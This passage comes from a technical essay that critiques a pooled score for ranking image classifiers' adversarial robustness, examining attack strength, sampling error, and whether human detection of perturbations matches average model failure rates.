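| Model Q | 5, 5, 9 | 5 | 2, 2, 9 | 2 | 5 |

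P has the larger median on both halves, but Q has the larger median overall. No common detection function can produce that pattern.

The median measures how large a change must be to fool a model on half the images, whereas the probability of damage measures how many images an attacker can use unnoticed. *RoBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure similar to the median, the half-distortion, which is the size of change that halves a model's clean accuracy. It is the median among images that the model labels correctly without an attack. The half-distortion fixes the loss of accuracy and measures the size of the change, although Klemenc and Trittenbach list RoBIC among the benchmarks with a fixed budget.

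Maho and colleagues report that robust accuracy falls roughly exponentially with distortion size in their tests, with an average R² of 99%. If two models followed such curves exactly and had the same clean accuracy, the one with the larger half-distortion would lead for every detector. If their clean accuracies differ, the curves can cross. The benchmark measures distortion as the root mean square change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. AlexNet, an early image network, has a clean accuracy of 56.8% and a half-distortion of 0.19, while a standard version of the newer ResNet50 has 77.9% and 0.10. By the exponential formula, their curves cross at about 0.10, so ResNet50 is safer only against viewers who notice an average change of less than a tenth of a colour step. AlexNet is nominally safer against everyone else, but at a change of 1 both networks fail on more than 98% of images.

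Scoring a model by the size of its smallest adversarial perturbation over all images does not correspond to a fixed detector either. It would rank two models correctly for a viewer whose detection threshold lies between their two scores, but that threshold changes with each pair. The score instead measures how small a change is enough for an attacker who can choose any image.

### Objections to means and medians

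Klemenc and Trittenbach reject these measures in favour of their own. They say that averages are sensitive to outliers and that the median is "biased by nature".

The objection to averages is sound. If B's largest size rose from 7/255 to 200/255, its mean would rise from 5.25/255 to 53.5/255, although nothing would change for viewers with thresholds of 7/255 or less. In terms of detectors, the mean is an area score whose upper bound is above every size found. A bound of 200/255 implies that 95% of viewers overlook changes larger than 9/255. Lowering the upper bound fixes this and turns the mean back into an ordinary area score. Klemenc and Trittenbach also show that the ranges of uncertainty around the mean sizes of Carmon-Semi and Rice-Overfit overlap in samples of fewer than 50 images, which is a reason to test more images, as their own experiment did with 200.

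The sample median is biased, but the bias is trivial with enough images. Suppose smallest perturbations follow an exponential distribution, the shape Maho and colleagues observed, with a mean of 1. The true median is then 0.693. The sample median averages 0.833 with three images, which is 20% too high, but 0.696 with 201 images, which is only 0.4% too high. The typical random error with 201 images is about 10%, nearly thirty times the bias. The bias also vanishes as the sample grows, so the median is consistent here. A better objection is that the median doesn't include a model of detection.

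The pooled score also has a small bias. Klemenc and Trittenbach's proof of unbiasedness takes the detection function as given, but the average detection function is computed from the same images as the sizes it is applied to. Each size is therefore compared with a list that includes it, and it cannot exceed itself. With four models and 200 images, this lowers every score by about 0.0006. Comparisons between models on the same image can add more bias, but the total cannot exceed 0.005. If this much bias is acceptable, the bias of the median is too.

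Their experiment compares the pooled score with two fixed budgets and with the single smallest perturbation, the weakest of the alternatives, but not with the median. They rightly object that this minimum approaches zero for every model as the number of images grows, but that is not evidence against the mean or the median. Carmon-Semi has the lowest curve at almost all sizes, so nearly any sensible score would rank it first.

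They also describe the Adversarial Vision Challenge as a comparison of average perturbation sizes, although its rules specify the median. The confusion may come from how participants reported their results. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which presents the winning method, gives the mean L2 size and a lead of 11.41% over the runner-up.

### The scores compared

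The third column of the table concerns changes such as a switch to logarithms, since merely changing the unit never affects the order.

| Score | Implied detector | Can a change of scale alter the order? | Influence of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at a fixed budget | Everyone notices just above the budget | No, if the budget is converted too | None |
| Area Under the Accuracy Curve | Thresholds spread evenly up to a chosen bound | Yes | None, if the bound is fixed in advance |
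| Area divided by clean accuracy | The same, but only for images each model labels correctly | Yes | None, if the range is fixed in advance |
| Expected Viable Performance | None shared by all models | Yes | None |
| Mean smallest perturbation | Thresholds spread evenly up to a bound above every size | Yes | None |
| Defense Optimality Index | Thresholds spread evenly up to the frontier's end | Yes | Values only, if every attack succeeds |
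| Median smallest perturbation | None | No, with an odd number of images | None |
| Half-distortion | None | No, if read directly from the curve | None |
| Single smallest perturbation | None | No | None |
| Pooled score | Thresholds distributed like the compared models' perturbation sizes | No | Values and order |

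## Errors from weak attacks and small samples

All the scores for ranking classifiers are calculated from the sizes of the smallest perturbations that attacks find. The wrong model can come first if weak attacks overestimate these sizes or if the limited sample of images is unrepresentative.

### How weak attacks distort a ranking

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that attacks find upper bounds on the smallest perturbation but cannot prove that these bounds are tight. A model that is merely hard to attack therefore looks robust.

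Suppose the attacks find the true sizes for model A from the earlier example, which are 1, 4, 8 and 9 in units of 1/255. For model B, whose true sizes are 3, 5, 6 and 7, they overstate each size by 40%:

| Size found | 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 8 | 8.4 | 9 | 9.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A | A | B | B | A | B | A | B |
| Larger sizes in the list | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

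The true sizes give pooled scores of 13/32 for A and 15/32 for B. The overstated sizes give 17/32 for A and 11/32 for B, so B now ranks first. Checking for dominance would not reveal the mistake, because B's sizes are now larger than A's at every place in the sorted lists. An overstatement of 15% would be enough to tie the two models, and one above about 29% would put B ahead.

If the attacks overstated the perturbation sizes for both models by 40%, the pooled scores would not change. A ranking by pooled score therefore requires only that the attacks come about equally close to the optimum on every model. An operator with a measured detection function also needs them to come close to the optimum, because overstated sizes make every model look safer than it is.

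A verifier is a program that, unlike an attack, tries to prove that no perturbation up to a given size can change the label. Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, use one to decide for each image whether a network can be fooled. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) combines verification with attacks, using proofs to give a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacks to give an upper bound.

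The gap between the bounds can be wide. On ten CIFAR-10 images, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the perturbation sizes it could prove safe were 1.5 to 2 times smaller than those at which projected gradient descent succeeded. If the true sizes for A and B could lie anywhere from half the size found to the full size, A's pooled score could be anything from 10/32 to 20/32, so proofs that loose could not rank the two models.

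### The Attack Optimality Index

Since the true optimum is usually out of reach, researchers compare attacks with one another. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. For each model and image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any attack found. Scionis and colleagues call the resulting robust accuracy curve the attack frontier and use it to define the Attack Optimality Index:

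index = (R − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (R − area under the frontier).

Both areas cover perturbation sizes from zero to the size at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. R is that upper size multiplied by the model's clean accuracy, which is the area for an attack that finds no adversarial examples in this range. An attack scores 100% if it matches the frontier on every image.

If the frontier for model B consists of its true sizes, 3, 5, 6 and 7, then R is 7 and the area under the frontier is the mean size, 5.25. An attack that finds sizes of 4.2, 7.0, 8.4 and 9.8 has an area of 6.3, because sizes above 7 count as 7. Its index is (7 − 6.3) ÷ (7 − 5.25), or 40%. An attack that overstates every size by 10% would have an index of 80%.

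The same attack can score very differently on different models. Cinà and colleagues report these results for three CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity:

| Attack | Obfuscated gradients | Certified defence | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, original code | 93.2% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, Foolbox | 76.0% | 93.4% | 96.5% |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 0.9% | 79.5% | 27.0% |

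Foolbox is a library of attack programs. Auto-PGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, and DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. A network with obfuscated gradients misdirects gradient-based attacks but may still be easy to fool. A tester who used only Foolbox's projected gradient descent would therefore overestimate that network's robustness relative to the other two networks.

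With no limit on perturbation size, DeepFool fools the first network on 91.8% of images, but its index there is 0.9%. The perturbations it finds are far larger than necessary. So although all attacks eventually succeed in Klemenc and Trittenbach's experiment, their success is not evidence that the perturbations they found are close to the smallest possible.

Implementations of the same attack can also differ in strength. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for Auto-PGD has an average index of 90.9%, while the version in another library reaches about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to a default setting that makes the weaker version restart five times at each perturbation budget, so it uses up its allowance before it reaches smaller budgets.

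### Attack ensembles

No single attack reached the frontier on every model, so Scionis and colleagues built ensembles that keep the best result from several attacks. They count each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds whatever raises the average index most per query. They chose the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

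For comparison, they estimated the index of AutoAttack by running it at ten perturbation sizes per model and joining the results with straight lines. The middle columns give the number of held-out networks on which the ensemble's index equals or exceeds AutoAttack's:

| Metric | 4,000 queries | 8,000 | 12,000 | Range of AutoAttack's index | Range of the largest ensemble's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
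| L1 | 8 of 13 | 12 | 13 | 96.3–99.2% | 98.3–99.2% |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 12 | 12 | 93.7–99.99% | 98.4–99.95% |
| L-infinity | 9 of 13 | 10 | 10 | 98.3–99.7% | 99.1–99.9% |

The variation in an attack's index between networks matters most for ranking. Under L2, AutoAttack's index varies by more than six points, so it overstates the robustness of some networks more than others. The largest ensemble's index varies by about 1.5 points.

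Such differences can change a ranking. Under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5, Cui's CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 70.9% and Engstrom's has 70.3%. Under the largest ensemble, the figures are 70.1% and 70.4%, which reverses the order. The gaps are only six and three images in 1,000, so neither ranking is reliable.

AutoAttack remains strong at attacking at one fixed budget, which is what it was designed to do. At the standard L-infinity budgets, the largest ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 networks and is 0.2 points weaker on average. Under L2, the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack on all 13 networks and is 1.5 points stronger on average.

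The index measures closeness to the best attack in the pool, not to the true optimum. If every attack in the pool overstated B's sizes by 40%, the frontier would be overstated too, and an attack that matched it would score 100% while still wrongly ranking B ahead of A. The comparison also favours the ensembles, because their attacks come from the pool that defines the frontier, while AutoAttack includes methods from outside it. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that because their pool contains only gradient-based attacks with full access to the model, it doesn't faithfully test defences that obfuscate gradients. A tester who suspects such a defence should add attacks that don't use gradients.

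### The attacks in the 2023 experiment

Klemenc and Trittenbach ran three methods from Foolbox, each with eight perturbation budgets: projected gradient descent, a variant with the Adam optimiser (which adapts the step size for each pixel value), and DeepFool. They describe this choice as arbitrary. The largest L-infinity ensemble of Scionis and colleagues also relies on three basic methods, but it uses 8,700 of its 12,000 queries for restarts from random starting points. Restarts help when a search gets stuck, which changing the perturbation budget may not fix.

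Klemenc and Trittenbach's attacks fooled Engstrom-Robust on 48% of images at 8/255. Scionis and colleagues tested an L-infinity network from the same developers, probably the same one, and AutoAttack fooled it on 49%. This rough comparison suggests that the older attacks were not much weaker than AutoAttack on this network at this size. It doesn't cover the other three networks, and the ranking depends on whether the attacks came equally close to AutoAttack's success rate on all four.

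The eight budgets may have caused a further error. Projected gradient descent tends to use most of its budget, so with only a few budgets, the sizes it finds cluster near those budgets. Suppose the budgets are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each size rounds up to the next budget. A's sizes become 1, 4, 8 and 16, and B's become 4, 8, 8 and 8. A's 8 is no longer larger than B's 5, 6 and 7, which have all become 8. The pooled scores are then 13/32 for A and 8/32 for B, which reverses the true order. B still comes first if a tie between two different entries in the list counts as half, which gives 15/32 for A and 13/32 for B.

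A search over budgets largely removes this error. Cinà and colleagues start at 1/255 under L-infinity. If the attack fails, they double the budget until it succeeds, and if it succeeds, they halve the budget until it fails. They then repeatedly test the midpoint of the remaining interval. The whole search takes ten steps. If the attack fails at 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255, the six remaining steps narrow the interval to about 0.06/255.

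### Failed attacks and clean errors

A failed attack counts as an infinite size, which adds nothing to that model's pooled score and raises the other models' scores. If the attacks failed only on B's weakest image, B's sizes would be 5, 6, 7 and infinity. A would then score 16/32 and B 12/32, so a single failure would reverse their order. The tester should therefore rerun a failed attack with more queries and a larger budget before recording infinity.

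Anyone who writes their own program for the pooled score should also correct Klemenc and Trittenbach's pseudocode. It resets the smallest perturbation size found so far once per model instead of once per image, so a small perturbation on one image prevents the program from recording larger ones on later images.

Images that a model mislabels without an attack have the opposite effect if the tester records them as zero. Suppose two models are equally robust on images they label correctly, but one mislabels 5% of unaltered images and the other 13%. The three possible conventions give three different results:

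| Treatment of clean errors | Model with 5% errors | Model with 13% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Size zero | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Infinite size | 0.518 | 0.474 |
| Left out | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

When a model mislabels an image before any attack, recording the required perturbation as infinite favors less accurate models, so zero is the right value for assessing risk. Leaving out the images that any model mislabels isolates resistance to perturbations, but the score then omits the risk from errors made without an attack.

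Under this restriction, the choice of models can affect the ranking in another way. Suppose A and B face the same four images, with their sizes matched to the images in order, and a third model mislabels the fourth image and withstands changes larger than 9/255 on the other three. A ranks ahead of B when all four images count. Dropping the fourth image leaves A with sizes 1, 4 and 8 and B with 3, 5 and 6. The scores become 17/27 for A and 16/27 for B, so B moves ahead. The restriction can also remove much of the sample. If four models each mislabel 10% of images, between 60% and 90% remain.

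### How precise a score from 200 images is

Each image contributes a number between 0 and 1 to the pooled score's average, namely the share of listed sizes that are larger than its own. For a model of roughly average robustness, these numbers are spread fairly evenly, and an even spread from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of √(1/12), or 0.289. With 200 images, the standard error is therefore about

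0.289 ÷ √200 = 0.020.

The list of sizes also varies with the sample, but this has little effect on the result. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.04.

The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.029 if the two models' results on the same image are unrelated. The error is smaller if images that are hard to alter for one model are also hard to alter for the other, and falls to about 0.013 if the correlation between the models' results is 0.8. The published scores of 0.43 for Rice-Overfit and 0.44 for Engstrom-Robust differ by less than even the smaller figure, and rounding alone could account for most of the gap, so the scores are not grounds for preferring either network. To make a difference of 0.01 equal to two standard errors, a tester would need about 1,300 images with that correlation and about 6,700 without any. Either number is feasible, since CIFAR-10 has 10,000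 test images.

Carmon-Semi's lead of 0.10 over Rice-Overfit is much more secure, at about 3.5 standard errors even if the two networks' results are unrelated. Klemenc and Trittenbach say their score gives statistically significant results with fewer than 50 images. But with 50 images and unrelated results, this lead would be only 1.7 standard errors, so the claim depends on the same images being easy or hard for both networks.

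### Resampling whole images

A tester can estimate the uncertainty without assuming a correlation. The results form a table with one row per image and one column per model. The tester draws 200 rows at random with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all. They rebuild the average detection function from these rows, recalculate every score and record the difference in score between each pair of models. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of each pair's differences gives an approximate confidence interval.

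Each row has to stay whole during resampling. Suppose B withstands perturbations exactly 10% larger than A does on every image, while the sizes vary widely between images. With whole rows, B's score is never worse than A's. If the tester drew images separately for each model, A would often score better by chance, and a consistent difference would look like noise.

Klemenc and Trittenbach also resampled their images, but only 50 times for each sample size. The fifth percentile of 50 results depends on the lowest two or three, so the edges of their error bands are uncertain. They plot a separate band for each model, which doesn't show directly how much the difference between two models varies.

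Resampling doesn't detect weak attacks. If the table overstates classifier B's perturbation sizes by 40% because the attack was weak, every resample will overstate them too, and testing more images would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

The pooled score still has a small bias, which is at most 0.005 with 200 images. The tester can remove this bias by comparing each size only with sizes from other images. For A and B on the same four images, this leaves 24 comparisons per model. A then scores 11/24 (0.458) instead of 0.406, and B scores 13/24 (0.542) instead of 0.469.

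## Whether human viewers behave like the average model

The average detection function stands in for human data, so its value for assessing risk depends on what people notice. Klemenc and Trittenbach justify it by assuming that the models' average sensitivity is "similar to the sensitivity of a potential detector". For this to hold, the chance that a person notices a perturbation must depend only on its size, but human studies contradict this, at least under the L-infinity metric. That chance must also follow the same function whichever model the attacker fools, which the studies barely test. Finally, people must begin to notice perturbations at about the sizes where the average model fails, and the studies give little support for this.

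### Perturbations of equal size

*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports the broadest test. It collected 30,369 judgements from computer science students at three institutions, using 20 attacks on six image sets. Ten of the attacks cause a finished classifier to make mistakes. The other ten are backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the classifier so that it responds to a hidden trigger, such as a small black-and-white square in the corner of an image.

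Each questionnaire contained 20 images or pairs of images. Some students compared each altered image with its original, others saw only three unaltered examples from the same image set, and the rest had no reference. The last column below corrects for guessing with the psychometric function described earlier, where the guess rate is the share of unaltered images that students flagged.

| Reference | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged | Altered images noticed, corrected for guessing |
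|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 75% |
| Three images from the same set | 62.2% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 67.9% | 23.7% | 58% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that people without a reference catch more alterations than people with examples from the same set, but the correction suggests that the group without a reference was only more inclined to call any image suspicious. Seeing the original does make a difference. People viewing an upload filter's pictures rarely have the original, so a detection function from side-by-side comparisons would overestimate how well they detect alterations.

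L-infinity size barely predicts which of the study's noise attacks (those that change many pixels slightly) people notice. Its rank correlation with the share of images flagged was 0.05 when students had reference images and 0.04 when they had none, partly because most of these attacks shared a budget of 8/255 and so hardly differed in L-infinity size. But attacks of nearly equal L-infinity size were not equally conspicuous, and L1 size, which adds up all the changes, had correlations of 0.78 and 0.71. For example, the largest change Carlini and Wagner's attack made to any value was on average slightly bigger than that of the fast gradient sign method, but its L2 size was only a quarter as large, and students spotted it in fewer than 30% of side-by-side pairs.

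A smaller, more recent survey supports the same conclusion. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) asked 127 people how altered various images looked. Two of the attacks, SimBA and SimBA-DCT, used the same search strategy and L-infinity budget. SimBA, which changes individual pixels, did poorly at escaping notice, while SimBA-DCT, which changes wave patterns across the image, did well.

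The gap between 84% and about 30% in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* calls for caution because these percentages are not detection rates. Each of the ten participants saw 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, and had to pick exactly 20. The four attacks' shares therefore had to average 50%, and one conspicuous attack automatically lowered the shares of the others. The order of the attacks is still informative.

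Some of these differences come from the metric. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), the researchers inspected sample images themselves to estimate when changes become visible. Measured by L-infinity size, on a scale of 255, the threshold was about 100 for an attack that concentrates its changes on the object and about 15 for one that spreads them evenly. Measured by the average change per pixel, it was about 15 for both. This is weak evidence, because the researchers judged only a few of their own images, but it fits the correlations that Liu and colleagues found.

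Whether people notice a change also depends on the picture. *GreedyFool* (2020) uses a formula that gives the smallest visible change around a pixel based on the brightness of its surroundings. On a scale from 0 to 255, the threshold is 20 on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white, so people should see a change of 5 on mid-grey but miss it on black or white. Texture also hides changes. Liu and colleagues found noise attacks harder to spot in the detailed photographs of ImageNet than in images of synthetic digits, which have plainer backgrounds.

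Finally, people notice more when they know what to look for. *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024) tested an attack that hides a second picture, which appears when software shrinks the image. Only 2 of 78 participants noted that an attack was present. When they had to pick out the attacked images, 37% wrongly marked unaltered ones. This attack is very different from the small perturbations in the CIFAR-10 comparison, but the result suggests that detection rates from alerted participants may not apply to people who don't expect an attack.

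A ranking can survive all of this if the differences average out, meaning that every model's alterations of a given size contain a similar mixture of patterns and backgrounds. But the mixture can depend on the model, because the operator keeps whichever attack finds the smallest change. Klemenc and Trittenbach's attacks include both projected gradient descent and DeepFool. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, projected gradient descent changed images more than twice as much in total as DeepFool did, although DeepFool's largest single change was bigger. If DeepFool tends to find the smallest change on one model and projected gradient descent on another, people may overlook the first model's alterations more often at the same L-infinity size. (Versions of DeepFool differ, so the size of this effect in the CIFAR-10 comparison is unknown.)

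A better metric would reduce the problem. LPIPS, which compares how a neural network processes two images, correlated at 0.81 and 0.75 with the share of noise attacks flagged. These correlations compare averages for whole attacks, so they do not show that LPIPS predicts what people notice in a single image. *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports LPIPS values but does not call its perturbations imperceptible, because a low value shows only that the measured distortion is low.

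### Attacks on robust and ordinary networks

Leaderboards compare robust networks with ordinary ones, and attacks on the two kinds may produce perturbations that look different. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a perturbation's appearance can depend on the target. In attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs, perturbations against a single ordinary network looked like noise, and a second network classified them no better than chance when given the perturbations alone. When the researchers averaged each photograph's perturbations over 270 networks, the outline of the object emerged, and people picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases. But the participants saw rescaled perturbations without the photographs, so the study does not measure how often they would notice an altered picture.

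*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 finding by Gaziv and colleagues that people misidentify images more easily when the attacker has targeted a robust network. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports that attacks on robust networks produce visible artefacts. This may be because robust networks withstand small changes, so successful attacks on them have to be larger. The detection function already accounts for the size of the change.

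None of these works compares how often people notice equal-sized perturbations made to fool robust and ordinary networks, so the ranking could be biased in either direction. People might mistake a perturbation that resembles part of an object for a natural detail but see noise as a defect. The ranking would then make robust networks look safer than they are. If people instead notice coherent shapes more readily than fine noise, the ranking would make robust networks look more vulnerable than they are.

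On CIFAR-10, attacks that make changes of up to 8/255 succeed on 33% of images for Carmon-Semi, 42% for Rice-Overfit and 100% for the Baseline. Carmon-Semi would lose its advantage over Rice-Overfit if people overlooked the alterations that fool it about 1.27 times as often as those that fool Rice-Overfit, for example 57% of them instead of 45%. To be as risky as the Baseline, the alterations that fool Carmon-Semi would have to be overlooked three times as often as those that fool the Baseline. Even a factor of three may be too low, because most alterations that fool the Baseline are so small that people probably overlook nearly all of them. Differences in how the alterations look could easily reverse the ranking of two similar networks, but would be unlikely to put an undefended network ahead of a robust one.

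### Assumed and measured detection rates

The average detection function for the four CIFAR-10 networks implies that people notice 30% of alterations at 2/255 and 56% at 8/255. In the closest human data, Redgrave and Czajka's bird survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, participants noticed more than 80% of alterations at 8/255. At face value, the average CIFAR-10 network detects fewer alterations of that size than people do.

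The comparison is only rough because the survey used bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Participants could also compare the five versions of each photograph, knew to look for alterations, and probably flagged some images by guessing.

The same paper allows a closer comparison, because it also tests 14 networks on the bird photographs, using seven training methods and two network designs. Averaging their failure rates under AutoAttack gives the viewer that the average detection function would assume for these photographs. The third column leaves out the images that each network mislabels without an attack:

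| Size | Assumed detection rate | Without clean errors | People in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0% | – |
| 1/255 | 64% | 35% | Almost always missed the change |
| 2/255 | 72% | 49% | Did poorly |
| 4/255 | 85% | 72% | Noticed more than half |
| 8/255 | 96% | 93% | Noticed more than 80% |

The assumed viewer notices 64% of changes of size 1/255, which real people almost always miss. Part of the error arises because the networks mislabel 45% of unaltered bird images. If the operator records these as size zero, the average detection function treats them as alterations that somebody noticed. Leaving them out lowers the rate to 35%, which is still far too high. Small sizes matter most because an attacker who wants to stay hidden will use the smallest change that works. Viewers who expect no alterations would probably miss even more, which would widen the gap.

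The average network thus seems more sensitive than human viewers to small changes in bird images and less sensitive than they are to changes of 8/255 in CIFAR-10 images, so a single correction factor could not fix both errors.

Other studies found different human thresholds. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers did no better than chance at identifying altered photographs of faces at 4/255, a size at which most participants in the bird survey noticed the change. *Pushing the Frontier* includes a second test, in which people labelled 25 altered and 25 unaltered images. For the paper's own attack, they flagged 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255, although they knew to look for alterations. The attacks in the study of faces target image generators, and those in *Pushing the Frontier* target language models that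 accept images, rather than classifiers. The assumed 56% falls within the measured rates at 8/255, but this is weak support because those rates range from 27% to more than 80%.

### Noticing a change and losing sight of the object

Even if the human and model numbers matched, they would measure different things. A model counts as sensitive to a perturbation when its label changes, whereas a person can notice a change without misreading the picture. *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) also equates the two, and does so openly. It applies "just noticeable difference", the term in experimental psychology for the smallest change a person can detect, to the point at which a model's label first becomes wrong.

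Bartoldson and colleagues studied when people can no longer recognize an altered image's original class. Their best network withstood AutoAttack at 8/255 on 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the network. The team considered an image valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images no longer showed their original class. For 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

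These 727 images are about 7% of the test set. The three people's own answers give a higher average error rate, about 10% of the whole test set, assuming they would have correctly labelled all 7,371 images that did not fool the network. The study is small, and its participants were all on the research team. Still, people apparently can no longer identify the class in only 7% to 10% of images at 8/255, while participants in the bird survey noticed more than 80% of alterations of that size. The four networks' average failure rate of 56% matches neither figure.

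An older study, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), also measured recognition, so it cannot supply a detection function. The 349 participants named the correct handwritten digit 90% of the time when distortion was below 14.29%, and 71% of the time when it was above. They could have noticed the changes at distortions well below those that made them misread a digit.

The distinction also affects what counts as damage. If a copyright-protected picture no longer shows the protected content, the attacker gains nothing by uploading it, even if no one notices the change. Counting such cases as successful attacks overstates the risk. The overstatement is probably greatest for robust networks, because fooling them takes larger changes.

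There is also little general reason to expect people to fail on the same images as models. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons found systematic differences between people and models on altered images, whether people saw the images briefly or for as long as they liked.

### When every model improves

If developers replaced all four CIFAR-10 networks with versions that withstand twice as large a change on every image, the assumed detection rate of 30% would apply at 4/255 instead of 2/255, and the rate of 56% would apply at 16/255 instead of 8/255. The assumed viewer would then need changes twice as large to detect them equally often, even though real viewers' eyesight had not changed.

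Choosing different networks has a similar effect. Using the 12 CIFAR-10 networks in Redgrave and Czajka's paper gives assumed detection rates of 42% at 2/255 and 74% at 8/255. These rates are considerably higher than in Klemenc and Trittenbach's experiment, which used pictures from the same image set. Stronger attacks may account for part of the difference, but neither attack strength nor the choice of networks has anything to do with viewers' eyesight.

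The change in assumed viewers can make the ranking wrong. Take models A and B from the earlier examples, with sizes of 1, 4, 8 and 9 and of 3, 5, 6 and 7. Suppose everyone notices changes of 9/255 or more and overlooks smaller ones:

| | Damage for A | Damage for B | Pooled score of A | Pooled score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 75% | 100% | 0.406 | 0.469 |
| Both withstand twice as much | 50% | 25% | 0.406 | 0.469 |

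Both models have become safer, and B is now safer than A. But the assumed thresholds doubled along with the perturbation sizes, so the pooled scores are unchanged and still rank A first.

### The function as a weighting

The best reply is that the method doesn't need the assumed viewer to be realistic. On this view, the average detection function only determines how much each perturbation size counts in a comparison, and Klemenc and Trittenbach claim to offer only a relative comparison. Doubling every size is then not a problem, because A still withstands a larger change than B in most random pairings of their images, and the pooled score correctly reflects this.

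The reply succeeds if the score is meant to describe how models perform relative to one another. It also succeeds for risk when one model dominates the other, because every detector then gives the same order. When the curves cross, the order depends on the weights, and only the sizes where real people's thresholds lie matter for risk. A model that does well between 20/255 and 30/255 ranks higher if many of its rivals fail there, even if every viewer would notice changes that large.

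Inaccurate weights can still produce the right order if they rank the same model first as people's true thresholds would. For Rice-Overfit and Engstrom-Robust, however, even the bird survey would not be enough to determine which model that is. The two networks' curves cross between 2/255 and 8/255, and the survey suggests that most thresholds lie between 1/255 and 8/255. The order depends on how the thresholds are distributed within that range.

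Treating the function as a weighting also doesn't support the other two premises. If people overlook one model's alterations more often than another's of the same size, a weighting of sizes common to all models can't correct for the difference. This defense also rules out calling the result a probability of damage, because a weighting that isn't based on viewers doesn't give the probability that an attack goes unnoticed.

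### Borrowing a detection function

An operator without human data could instead borrow a detection function from a study of other images. This goes against Klemenc and Trittenbach's advice to use a separate function for each application. But a borrowed function stays the same when someone adds or improves a model, which removes the problem with doubled sizes. Other people can also check the function against new evidence.

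The result depends heavily on the source. Suppose one operator reads the bird survey as saying that people overlook 95% of changes at 1/255, 40% at 4/255 and 15% at 8/255. (The survey's description is less exact, so these values are illustrative.) Another uses the second test in *Pushing the Frontier*, where people overlooked 72.6% at 8/255 and 58% at 16/255, and assumes that they overlook everything at size zero. With straight lines between and beyond these points, the probabilities of damage are:

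| Source of the function | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Bird survey | 40% | 35% |
| *Pushing the Frontier* | 81.6% | 82.0% |

The second source roughly doubles both probabilities and turns B's five-point lead into a negligible lead for A. Borrowed functions therefore estimate expected damage poorly. They are more useful for ranking classifiers, if the operator tries several plausible functions and trusts only the rankings they agree on.

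Anyone who borrows detection data from another study should also correct for false alarms. In the study by Liu and colleagues, students without a reference image flagged 48.8% of unaltered images from MNIST-M, a set of digits on coloured backgrounds, but at most 5.5% of those from ImageNet. Without a correction, the MNIST-M answers would imply that people detect a change in nearly half of all images that have none.

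Careless answers can also spoil the data. Liu and colleagues abandoned a version of their study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, after 200 questionnaires. Participants reported a difference in about half of the pairs, whether the two images were identical or completely different. Fazlija and colleagues screened their 346 participants for colour blindness and checked that they understood the task. Their study, which collected more than 34,000 ratings, is a good model to follow, but it cannot show how detection depends on the size of an attack because it concerns attacks without a size limit.

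Using an AI model as the viewer would avoid recruiting people. Fazlija and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o consistently flagged altered images for four of their six attacks. People could see the alterations in all six, so an operator who relied on GPT-4o would have overestimated how often two of the attacks go unnoticed. Newer models may do better, but an operator would need human answers to find out.

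Running a small test on the operator's own images may be a better use of time than searching for the ideal function to borrow. The students who had three reference images took a median of 66 seconds to judge 20 images. At that pace, 20 people could provide 400 judgements in about 22 minutes of combined time. With 100 judgements at each of four perturbation sizes, the margin of error at each size would be about 10 percentage points if the answers were independent. The actual margin would be somewhat wider because each person judges several images. By comparison, the published detection rates at 8/255 differ by more than 50 points.
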